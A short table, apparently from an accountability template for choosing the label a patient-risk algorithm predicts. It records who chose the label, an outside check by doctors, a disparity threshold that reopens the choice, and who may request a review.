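| Who chose the label | Names, roles and date, with a note of any label that a vendor or AI tool recommended |
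| Outside check | Doctors will examine 500 randomly chosen patients by 1 June |
| Evidence that reopens the choice | The label misses serious illness at least 10 percentage points more often in one group than in another |
| Who can ask for a review | Any patient, doctor or patients' group. A panel that includes patients replies in writing within 60 days and can order a new label |
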